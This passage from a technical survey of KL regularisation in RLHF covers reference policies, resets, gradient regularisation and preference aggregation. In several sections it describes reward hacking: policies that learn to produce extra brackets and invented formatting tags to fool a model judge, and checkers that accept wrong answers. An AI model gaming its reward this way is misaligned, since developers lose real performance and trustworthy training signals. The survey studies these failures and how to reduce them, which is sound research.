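The step from $w$ to $\log(1/w)$ is sound, and 13.8 is a small divergence. A policy that diverges by an average of 0.05 per token reaches a total of 15 over a 300-token answer. The harmful behaviour is favoured if it gains more reward than it loses to the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the divergence. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is up to 1.4 and outweighs any possible gain. At $\beta=0.05$ it is up to 0.7, and the gain can exceed it. Long agent tasks make the problem worse, since reward can accumulate over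 the episode while the penalty for switching stays fixed.

The argument depends most on how much probability real reference policies assign to simple, harmful behaviour. Kwa and colleagues' search is mildly reassuring, because the overrated text it found was far too improbable under the reference policy to be worth using. But an automatic search over tokens produced that text, whereas Cohen and colleagues are concerned with behaviour that is easy to describe. Training also has to sample the behaviour before it can reinforce it, though a more capable agent that can reason about its reward might not have to find the behaviour by chance.

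### Cheating and honest answers with the same reward

If a checking program accepts both an honest solution and a cheating one, they get equal reward. The closed form then predicts that the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference policy. By this prediction, training can make accepted answers more common but can't change the share of them that are cheats. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline and tests how far real training departs from it.

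They trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. After training on the checker's reward, the results were:

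| Accepted wrong answer | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by no other problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| Shared by all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The difference arises because one network handles all the problems. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer less likely on the others too, and when the checker accepts it, the update makes it more likely. The updates therefore mostly discourage a wrong answer that the checker accepts on only one problem, but not one that it accepts on all of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

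The rise to 16% isn't reliable on its own, because it is an average over ten runs, one of which reached 56%, and the median was below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, however, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points, and all ten runs got worse. The size of the training steps, which doesn't appear in the closed form, can therefore determine whether training suppresses or spreads cheating. Li and colleagues also found that two corrections to the checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. They recommend looking first for wrong answers that the model already gives to many different prompts. The experiment used a tiny model and no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how well a strong penalty would hold a large model to its original ratio.

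### Bounded rewards, ensembles, fresh labels and early stopping

Limiting the range of the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in Kwa and colleagues' sense, but the limit must be chosen with $\beta$ in mind. With scores capped at 10, the best policy gives the one-in-a-million answer about 2% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta=0.5$. An overrated answer stays rare only if the cap is well below $\beta$ times the log of one over its original probability. A capped reward can still be incorrect, as with Li and colleagues' checker, which gave only 0 or 1.

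An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, ensembles helped on some tasks and hurt on others. An ensemble also misses any mistake that all its models share.

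Fresh labels correct the reward model where the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that if developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the true reward rises by an extra $b\,d\log k$. Taken literally, the formula implies that every round can repeat the first round's gain, so four rounds would reach a peak four times as high. This is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Bakshi and Bose provide direct evidence that fresh labels help, since labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most of the remedies they tried.

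Early stopping needs a signal that the true reward has begun to fall. Aouad and colleagues' rule is to let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it depends on $p$, which nobody knows for real prompts. Miao and colleagues train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then measure how far each new answer lies from the reference policy's answers in the reward model's internal representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were extreme outliers. Developers can use the share of outliers to decide when to stop, or penalise the distance during training to discourage such answers. However, GPT-4 decided which answers counted as exploitation, so the method has been shown to find only exploitation that GPT-4 can detect. An unusually good answer might also be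 an outlier.

Bakshi and Bose derive a stopping rule from the chi-squared bound. If the reward model's errors on the planner's candidates have standard deviation $\sigma$, the true gain is at least the apparent gain minus $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Picking the best of 256 candidates makes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ about 16, while the top score is typically only 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The choice is therefore safe in the worst case only if $\sigma$ is less than about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. Under their rule, the planner searches only as hard as its error estimate justifies, and it doesn't search at all if $\sigma$ is at least as large as the scores' standard deviation.

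The researchers estimated $\sigma$ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates. The rule was the safest remedy they tested, keeping 86–94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, where unrestricted search had often failed completely. But it was overcautious on tasks where search would have helped. If the person who ranks the pairs shares the reward model's bias, the estimate of $\sigma$ will be too low and the planner will search too hard.

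## Which reference policy to use, and when to change or drop it

The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, but it can be any other policy, and changing it changes the result of training on the same reward. The list below gives the main options, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network being trained.

| Reference policy | Update rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
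| Fine-tuned starting model, $\pi_0$ | Never changes | Keep answers close to those the reward model learned from |
| Base model, before any fine-tuning | Never changes | Preserve what the model learned from its original text |
| Stronger model | Never changes | Start from better answers |
| Several models | Never change | Combine the models' strengths |
| Moving average | $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\rho\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\rho)\,\theta$ after each update | Slow the policy down without fixing where it ends up |
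| Periodic reset | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\pi$ every $R$ steps | Let the policy keep improving |
| None | No penalty | Save memory and remove the limit on learning |

### The starting model, the base model or a stronger one

The penalty starts at zero if the policy starts as a copy of the reference. A fine-tuned policy has a positive penalty from the start if the reference is the base model. For example, if the policy gives its typical answers 1,000 times as often as the base model does, the penalty is $\beta\log 1{,}000$, or $6.9\beta$, and training can reduce it by undoing the fine-tuning. The base model is therefore a natural reference mainly when reinforcement learning also starts from it. The reward model is also most reliable near the fine-tuned model, because people usually compared that model's answers, which is another reason to use it as the reference.

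Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared several reference policies for DPO. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Tulu 2, on 64,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 804 instructions with its own, and the scores were corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

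With its own starting version as the reference, Mistral's score rose from 7.57 to 14.03 at $\beta=0.1$, the value used in earlier projects. The score peaked at 16.25 at $\beta=0.01$ and fell to 12.36 at $\beta=0.005$. Tulu did best at $\beta=0.02$ and degenerated at $\beta=0.005$. The best settings were thus five to ten times weaker than the usual one and close to the point where training failed. Because the penalty applies to the whole answer and doesn't limit the change in each token, a weak penalty let the policy change the probabilities of a few tokens enormously. The token that marks the end of an answer lost the most probability, so answers became longer.

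Liu and colleagues then used stronger models as the reference, choosing the best $\beta$ for each:

| Model in training | Score before DPO | Own starting version as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Llama 3 was by far the strongest of these models, with a score of 34.40, but as a reference it helped only Tulu, which comes from the same family. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model being trained, though their only measure of compatibility is whether the two models come from the same family.

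The DPO formula suggests another reason for the gains. It adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the reference's own preference between the answers. With a suitable stronger reference, the best $\beta$ was 1, so a given reward gap contributed 50 to 100 times less than at $\beta=0.02$ or 0.01. The policy was therefore largely learning to copy the stronger model's preferences. Mistral's 20.25 was just below the 20.55 that its reference scored without further training. The two models are the same size, so a developer could have used the reference instead.

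### Several reference models

With $K$ reference models, a developer can penalise a weighted average of the divergences, $\sum_i\alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$, where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Moving the weights inside the logarithm turns the average into a single divergence from the models' weighted geometric mean, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The best policy is then

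$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{K}\pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}\Big)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

An earlier method by Le and colleagues optimised an approximation whose solution uses the harmonic mean instead. Suppose one model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives them with 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. With equal weights, the combined references are:

| How the models are combined | A | B | C |
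|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean (exact solution) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean (approximation) | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

The geometric mean favours B, the only answer to which both models assign a reasonably high probability. If any model gives an answer zero probability, the combined reference does too. This works against one of the paper's reasons for using several models, which is to broaden the range of knowledge and language available to the policy. The ordinary average would keep each model's distinctive answers, and it becomes the effective reference if the developer penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$ instead. The paper's other results concern how much data such training needs. The paper doesn't test the method on trained models.

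### Resetting the reference to the latest policy

As a policy improves, it moves away from a fixed reference, and the penalty can eventually outweigh any further gain in reward. Periodic resets avoid this by replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy every $R$ training steps, which returns the penalty to zero.

The closed form shows what this does if each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, so

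$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad\text{and after } k \text{ rounds}\qquad \pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}=\pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the best policy for a single round with regularisation strength $\beta/k$. In the earlier three-answer example, one round at $\beta=1$ raises the probability of the best answer from 0.05 to 0.21. A second round raises it to 0.52, the same as a single round at $\beta=0.5$, and after ten rounds it is 0.9998. With enough resets, the original reference policy no longer limits the result, however large $\beta$ is.

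By this formula, resets have no advantage over a smaller $\beta$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets can have an advantage in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model both to label the comparisons and to supply the true reward. The table gives the share of summaries that this model preferred to the human-written ones.

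| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

With GRPO, resets gave a large improvement in three of the four cases. On the smaller Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ did as well as resets. The researchers also compared a run with resets at $\beta=0.3$ with a single run at $\beta=0.06$. The two should have the same optimum after five rounds. At about that point, they had similar scores from the learned reward model, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher true reward.

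They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. This schedule has the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. It worked better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as resets, so the difference between the schedule and resets must come from how training reaches the optimum.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the reward model's scores, for instance where a particular arrangement of brackets makes a judge accept a wrong answer. A maximum is sharp if small changes to the policy network's parameters lower the score a lot, and flat if they barely lower it.

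Their theory starts from pairs of similar answers to which the reward model gives very different scores. Suppose two answers lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other, but their scores differ by more than $K$. If the true reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the true gap is at most $L\delta$. If $K>L\delta$, the reward model must be wrong about the pair, and its Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

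$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P_{\text{sharp}},$$

where $P_{\text{sharp}}$ is the probability that two of the policy's answers form such a pair. With $K=3$ and $L\delta=1$, the bound is about a tenth of $P_{\text{sharp}}$. The researchers prove that flat maxima limit this probability, but only for policies whose actions vary continuously and follow a normal distribution. Text has no obvious measure of distance. A maximum can also be flat and still be wrong, in which case the theory gives no protection.

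Their measurements on the smaller Pythia model fit the explanation. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the parameters, became large. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter, and the reward model's error on the policy's answers fell. The next round then started from a region where the reward model was more accurate, and its penalty kept the policy near that region, which a scheduled $\beta$ doesn't do. Because these improvements came after the reward levelled off, stopping a round at that point would lose much of the benefit. Rounds of 400 steps worked better than shorter ones, though the researchers mostly used 200 to save computing time.

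If flatness is what matters, training can aim for it directly. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average score from the reward model and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the slope gentler. In one mathematics experiment, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

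The researchers tested this on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to generate the comparisons and judge the results. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped runs early based on the win rate in training.

| Regularisation | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
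| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, but resets beat the ordinary penalty at only one. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models, resets again beat the penalty only once in three attempts, with the most accurate reward model. If resets work by avoiding the reward model's errors, one might expect them to help most when it is inaccurate. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so they may have included too few rounds for resets to help. The ordinary penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the three attempts, a larger difference than any between the methods.

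The evidence for gradient regularisation itself is stronger. Increasing the regularisation lowered the reward model's error on the policy's answers, sometimes below its level before training, which supports a causal link between flatness and accuracy. But all the models were small, and most results come from single runs.

### Limiting each update and limiting total drift

Regularisation in RLHF has two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to keep each new policy close to the last one, $\pi_t$, because each update relies on a limited batch of answers and a large update can ruin the policy. The second is to keep the final policy near the starting policy, where the reward model is accurate and the model's existing abilities are intact. For this purpose, distance is measured from the reference policy.

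PPO limits each update by clipping. Once an update has made a token more likely by a set amount, typically 20%, training stops rewarding a further increase. Clipping does not limit total drift, because fifty increases of 20% make a token about 9,100 times as likely. A penalty for distance from the reference counters drift but doesn't keep each update small, since a single bad batch could move the policy a long way before the penalty pulls it back.

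He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two limits come into conflict as training goes on. The policy has to stay near both $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$, and these move apart. They combine the two in one penalty:

$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big].$$

This is the same formula as for several reference models, with the latest policy as one of them. The effective reference is therefore proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, and it changes as the policy improves.

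The long-run effect of $\alpha$ follows from the closed form. If the reward stays fixed and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{c_t r}$, where

$$c_t=(1-\alpha)\,c_{t-1}+\frac{1}{\beta},\qquad c_0=0,\qquad c_t\to\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}.$$

The policy thus converges to the same result as under an ordinary penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$, but in smaller steps. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the first round multiplies probabilities by $e^{r}$, the second brings the total factor to $e^{1.9r}$, and the factor approaches $e^{10r}$ over further rounds. The standard objective corresponds to $\alpha=1$, while $\alpha=0$ gives periodic resets, with no limit on total drift.

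He and colleagues added the combined penalty to PPO and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A larger language model preferred the resulting answers over the starting model's in 88.4% of comparisons, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. Keeping PPO's clipping as well raised this to 90.4%. Some of the gain could come from a weaker pull towards the starting model, because the pull's long-run strength is $\alpha\beta$ instead of $\beta$. But the combined penalty also gave more reward at the same KL divergence, which a weaker pull alone wouldn't explain. That reward is the learned reward model's score, so this comparison does not show that true reward improved.

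In a related method, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, weight each answer by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how far the policy has moved from both the last policy and the reference policy. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report 14.8% more reward than PPO and a 16% smaller divergence from the reference.

A moving-average reference mainly limits how fast the policy changes. With $\rho=0.99$, it lags about 100 updates behind a steadily moving policy but keeps following it. DeepMind's efficient exploration experiment used such an average as its reference. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies a side effect in image-generating models. Methods in this field often pull the policy towards a moving copy of itself so that it doesn't move away from bad images without limit, but the same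 pull can keep the policy from learning fully from good images. If the pull is as strong as the reward signal, the policy settles halfway between the copy's prediction and the good example.

Cao and colleagues therefore use the moving copy only for images with below-average rewards, where it holds constant how strongly training pushes the model away from the image. A separate frozen copy of the original model limits total drift. They report a consistently better trade-off between reward and image quality.

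### Penalising only doubtful answers

The KL penalty applies to all answers, including those that the reward model scores correctly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), another method for image models, applies it only to the images whose scores look least trustworthy. It measures each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the other images in the batch that it beats under the training reward, then subtracting the average share it beats under two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on a test of legible text but averages only 40% under the other two models, its uncertainty is 0.55.

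Penalising roughly the most uncertain 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking in the experiments. The method also resets the reference policy periodically, because a fixed one slowed learning later in training. A pessimistic score lowers the reward of an uncertain image directly, whereas the gate only penalises the policy for moving towards that image. Like an ensemble, the gate misses any mistake that all the reward models share.

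### Training on comparisons without a reference

A reference policy takes up memory and computing time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four large models in a standard PPO system, alongside the policy, reward model and value network. The reference policy needs no training, but it has to process every answer.

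The simplest way to remove the reference policy from DPO is to use $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the implied reward, without dividing by the reference probability. Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. In effect, the reference becomes a uniform distribution, under which gibberish is as likely as fluent text. On Mistral, this version scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long.

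Successful methods without a reference add some other constraint. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide the log-probability by the number of tokens $|y|$ and require the preferred answer to win by a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-m\right)\right].$$

Averaging over tokens removes the disadvantage that long answers otherwise have. ORPO, which also uses no reference policy, adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers.

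The SimPO and ORPO papers both reported better results than DPO, but such comparisons depend on how well the researchers tuned DPO. In a setting comparable to the one Liu and colleagues used, ORPO scored 14.7. An earlier DPO model trained with $\beta=0.1$ scored only 13.42, but DPO reached 16.25 with $\beta=0.01$. Liu and colleagues didn't test SimPO, so their result doesn't show whether tuning DPO would also remove SimPO's advantage.

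### Dropping the penalty when answers are checkable

The case for dropping the penalty is stronger when a program can check the answers. The reward then doesn't come from a learned model, which becomes unreliable away from its training data, and good reasoning may look very different from what the starting model writes. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore removed the KL penalty for mathematical reasoning but kept PPO-style clipping, which limits each update. According to Ackermann and colleagues, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it.

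Ackermann and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, show that results depend heavily on the checker. In one version, a program compared the final answer with the known solution. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the solution and graded the response.

| Regularisation | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Model as judge, 0.5B policy | Model as judge, 1.5B policy |
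|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty reduced accuracy on the smaller model and made little difference on the larger one. With the judge, training without regularisation reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained this way had learned to produce extra brackets and invented formatting tags that the judge rewarded. The researchers didn't tune $\beta$ for these tests, so a better value might have brought the penalty's results closer to those of gradient regularisation.

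A checking program doesn't prevent all unwanted changes. On the harder MATH problems, the unregularised policy improved at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. By step 1,000 it had improved further on the easiest fifth of problems but had lost some of its gains on the rest, with accuracy on the second-easiest fifth falling from 76.2% to 73.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on every fifth ended higher than it had been at step 250.

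### Forgetting, and training on the model's own samples

The reference policy is supposed to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, as well as guard against a flawed reward. The KL penalty isn't always enough to preserve those abilities. InstructGPT's RLHF training also included pretraining text to keep the model from getting worse on standard language tests.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among models that had learned a new task about equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained by imitation, even without a KL penalty. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to reach solutions with a smaller divergence.

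Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Of all the policies that always solve the problem, the closest to the original keeps the two methods in proportion, using A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.9. If a developer instead trains the model to imitate solutions that all use method B, the divergence rises to $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own samples and reinforces both methods, so it tends towards the closer policy, although sampling can still make a rare method rarer.

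Training on the model's own samples can therefore partly replace the reference policy when the reward is correct. It doesn't protect against a wrong reward, because training also reinforces any sampled answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. For example, the policy whose accuracy fell to 1.9% had trained on its own samples throughout.

Forgetting is also hard to detect from training metrics alone. Developers usually measure the KL divergence only on the training prompts. If those are all mathematics problems, a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the model still translates or follows safety instructions as well as before. This is true whether a penalty or the model's own sampling kept the divergence small. A developer who drops the penalty, or resets the reference many times, has to test those other abilities separately.

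## Combining feedback from people who disagree

A reward model trained on many people's judgements gives each answer a single score, even when those people disagree about which answer is better, as they often do. In the early language-model studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed in 2023, labellers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 63% to 77% of comparisons.

An agreement rate doesn't show why people differ. A rate of 70% could mean that everyone has the same values but picks the better answer only 82% of the time. It could also mean that nobody makes mistakes, and 82% of people prefer one answer while 18% prefer the other. In the first case, collecting more labels averages out the errors. In the second, it only measures the split more precisely, and the developer still has to decide what to do about the 18%.

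### Five people and three answers

Suppose three of five people rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and nobody makes mistakes. The table gives the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each rival. But if people compare all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry model scores B at 1.55, A at 1.24 and C at 0. This ranking matches the totals in the table, as the Borda count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts. No three scores can reproduce the preference rates for all three pairs, and the fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

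Without C, the model puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Nobody ranks C first, yet including it changes the winner.

How often C appears also matters. Suppose the policy generates both answers in each pair independently, giving A, B and C with probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$. The fitted reward then puts A first exactly when

$$q_A+q_B>4\,q_C,$$

which means that C makes up less than 20% of the policy's answers. If the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the first reward model puts B first. Training on that reward at $\beta=1$ cuts C's share to 11%. If the developer then collects fresh comparisons from the trained policy, the new reward model puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind.

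Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. These rankings alone don't show which choice is better for the group on average. If the three like B almost as much as A and the other two strongly dislike A, B is better. If the three strongly prefer A and the other two only slightly prefer B, A is better.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem of intensity with a hypothetical college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but some low-income students lose advice they need to afford college.

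Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large such losses can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. People compare answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own utilities with reliability $\kappa$. (The paper calls this number $\beta$, but it isn't the regularisation strength.) Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that policy $\pi$ gives across the population. The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, reference policies and KL limits $\tau$, of

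$$\frac{\max_{\pi:\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau}\ U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{learned}})},$$

when the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy can give people half the average utility they could have had.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}} .$$

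Gölz and colleagues suggest $\kappa\approx4.6$ as a plausible value. At that value, a person picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, and $D(\kappa)$ is about 2.3.

The proof uses a population much like the chatbot's users. Suppose 19% of people value the answer about the grant at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the grant answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The grant answer has an average utility of 0.19, and each of the others has 0.08. But at $\kappa=4.6$ every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50. Members of the minority care ten times as much as members of the majority, but because the logistic function flattens out, each of them moves the result only about four times as far from an even split. If the shares are adjusted to make the split exact, all the answers look alike in the data, and no method can do better than guessing.

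Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle reveal the minority, because the same people would keep choosing the same answer. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other, including RLHF and Nash learning. Nash learning, covered in the next section, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons.

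The bounds at $\kappa=4.6$ are:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, one comparison per person | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nash learning | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.3, at most 5.5 | No general upper bound |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two have the same optimum in this model. As $\kappa$ grows, the distortion of Nash learning approaches $\kappa/2$, while that of RLHF without a KL limit is between about $\kappa$ and about $\kappa^2/4$.

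### How a KL limit can make the choice worse

With a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers, here called X, Y and Z. In a version with $\kappa=4.6$, 96% of people value Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0. The other 4% value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The average values are 0.96 for Z, 0.21 for X and 0.04 for Y.

Nearly all comparisons in the dataset involve Z. X wins 4.6% of its comparisons with Z. Y wins 4.9% because its few supporters almost always choose it. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X, even though about 70% of people would choose X over Y. The dataset contains hardly any direct comparisons between the two.

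Without a KL limit, the mistake would be harmless, since the policy would choose Z. But suppose the reference policy produces X and Y about half the time each and almost never Z. With a limit of $\log 2$, the policy can move nearly all its probability to X or to Y but can't make Z common. RLHF picks Y, and people get about a fifth of the utility they would get from X. At $\kappa=10$, a similar population makes X more than 600 times as good as Y. Nash learning could lose at most a factor of 5 there, because it compares the policies the limit allows with one another.

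The example depends on a dataset very different from what the reference policy produces. Developers often collect comparisons of the reference policy's own answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. If the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair jointly rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any $\kappa$. The researchers raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by the same kind of fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

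### A separate reward for each group

One remedy is to record who made each comparison. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a reward for each of $M$ parties, where a party is a person or a group, and then choose one policy for everyone. Party $m$'s reward is

$$r_m(x,y)=a_m^\top U^\top\phi(x,y)+c_0 .$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ holds $d$ features of the prompt and answer, $U$ reduces them to $r$ combinations that all parties share, and $a_m$ gives the party's own weights on those combinations. Sharing $U$ lets each party's comparisons help to estimate the others' rewards. With $n$ comparisons per party, the error in each reward is at most on the order of

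$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Fitting each party alone would give about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so sharing helps only when $M$ is well above $r^2\log d$. With 4,096 features and two shared combinations, that is about 33 parties.

The developer then has to choose how to weigh the parties. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ gives party $m$, a standard family of welfare functions is

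$$W_p(\pi)=\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M V_m(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1 .$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the average, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, called Nash welfare (a different idea from Nash learning). As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the reward of the worst-off party. The three can favour three different policies:

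| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.55** | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| II | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | **0.42** | 0.30 |
| III | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.37 | **0.35** |

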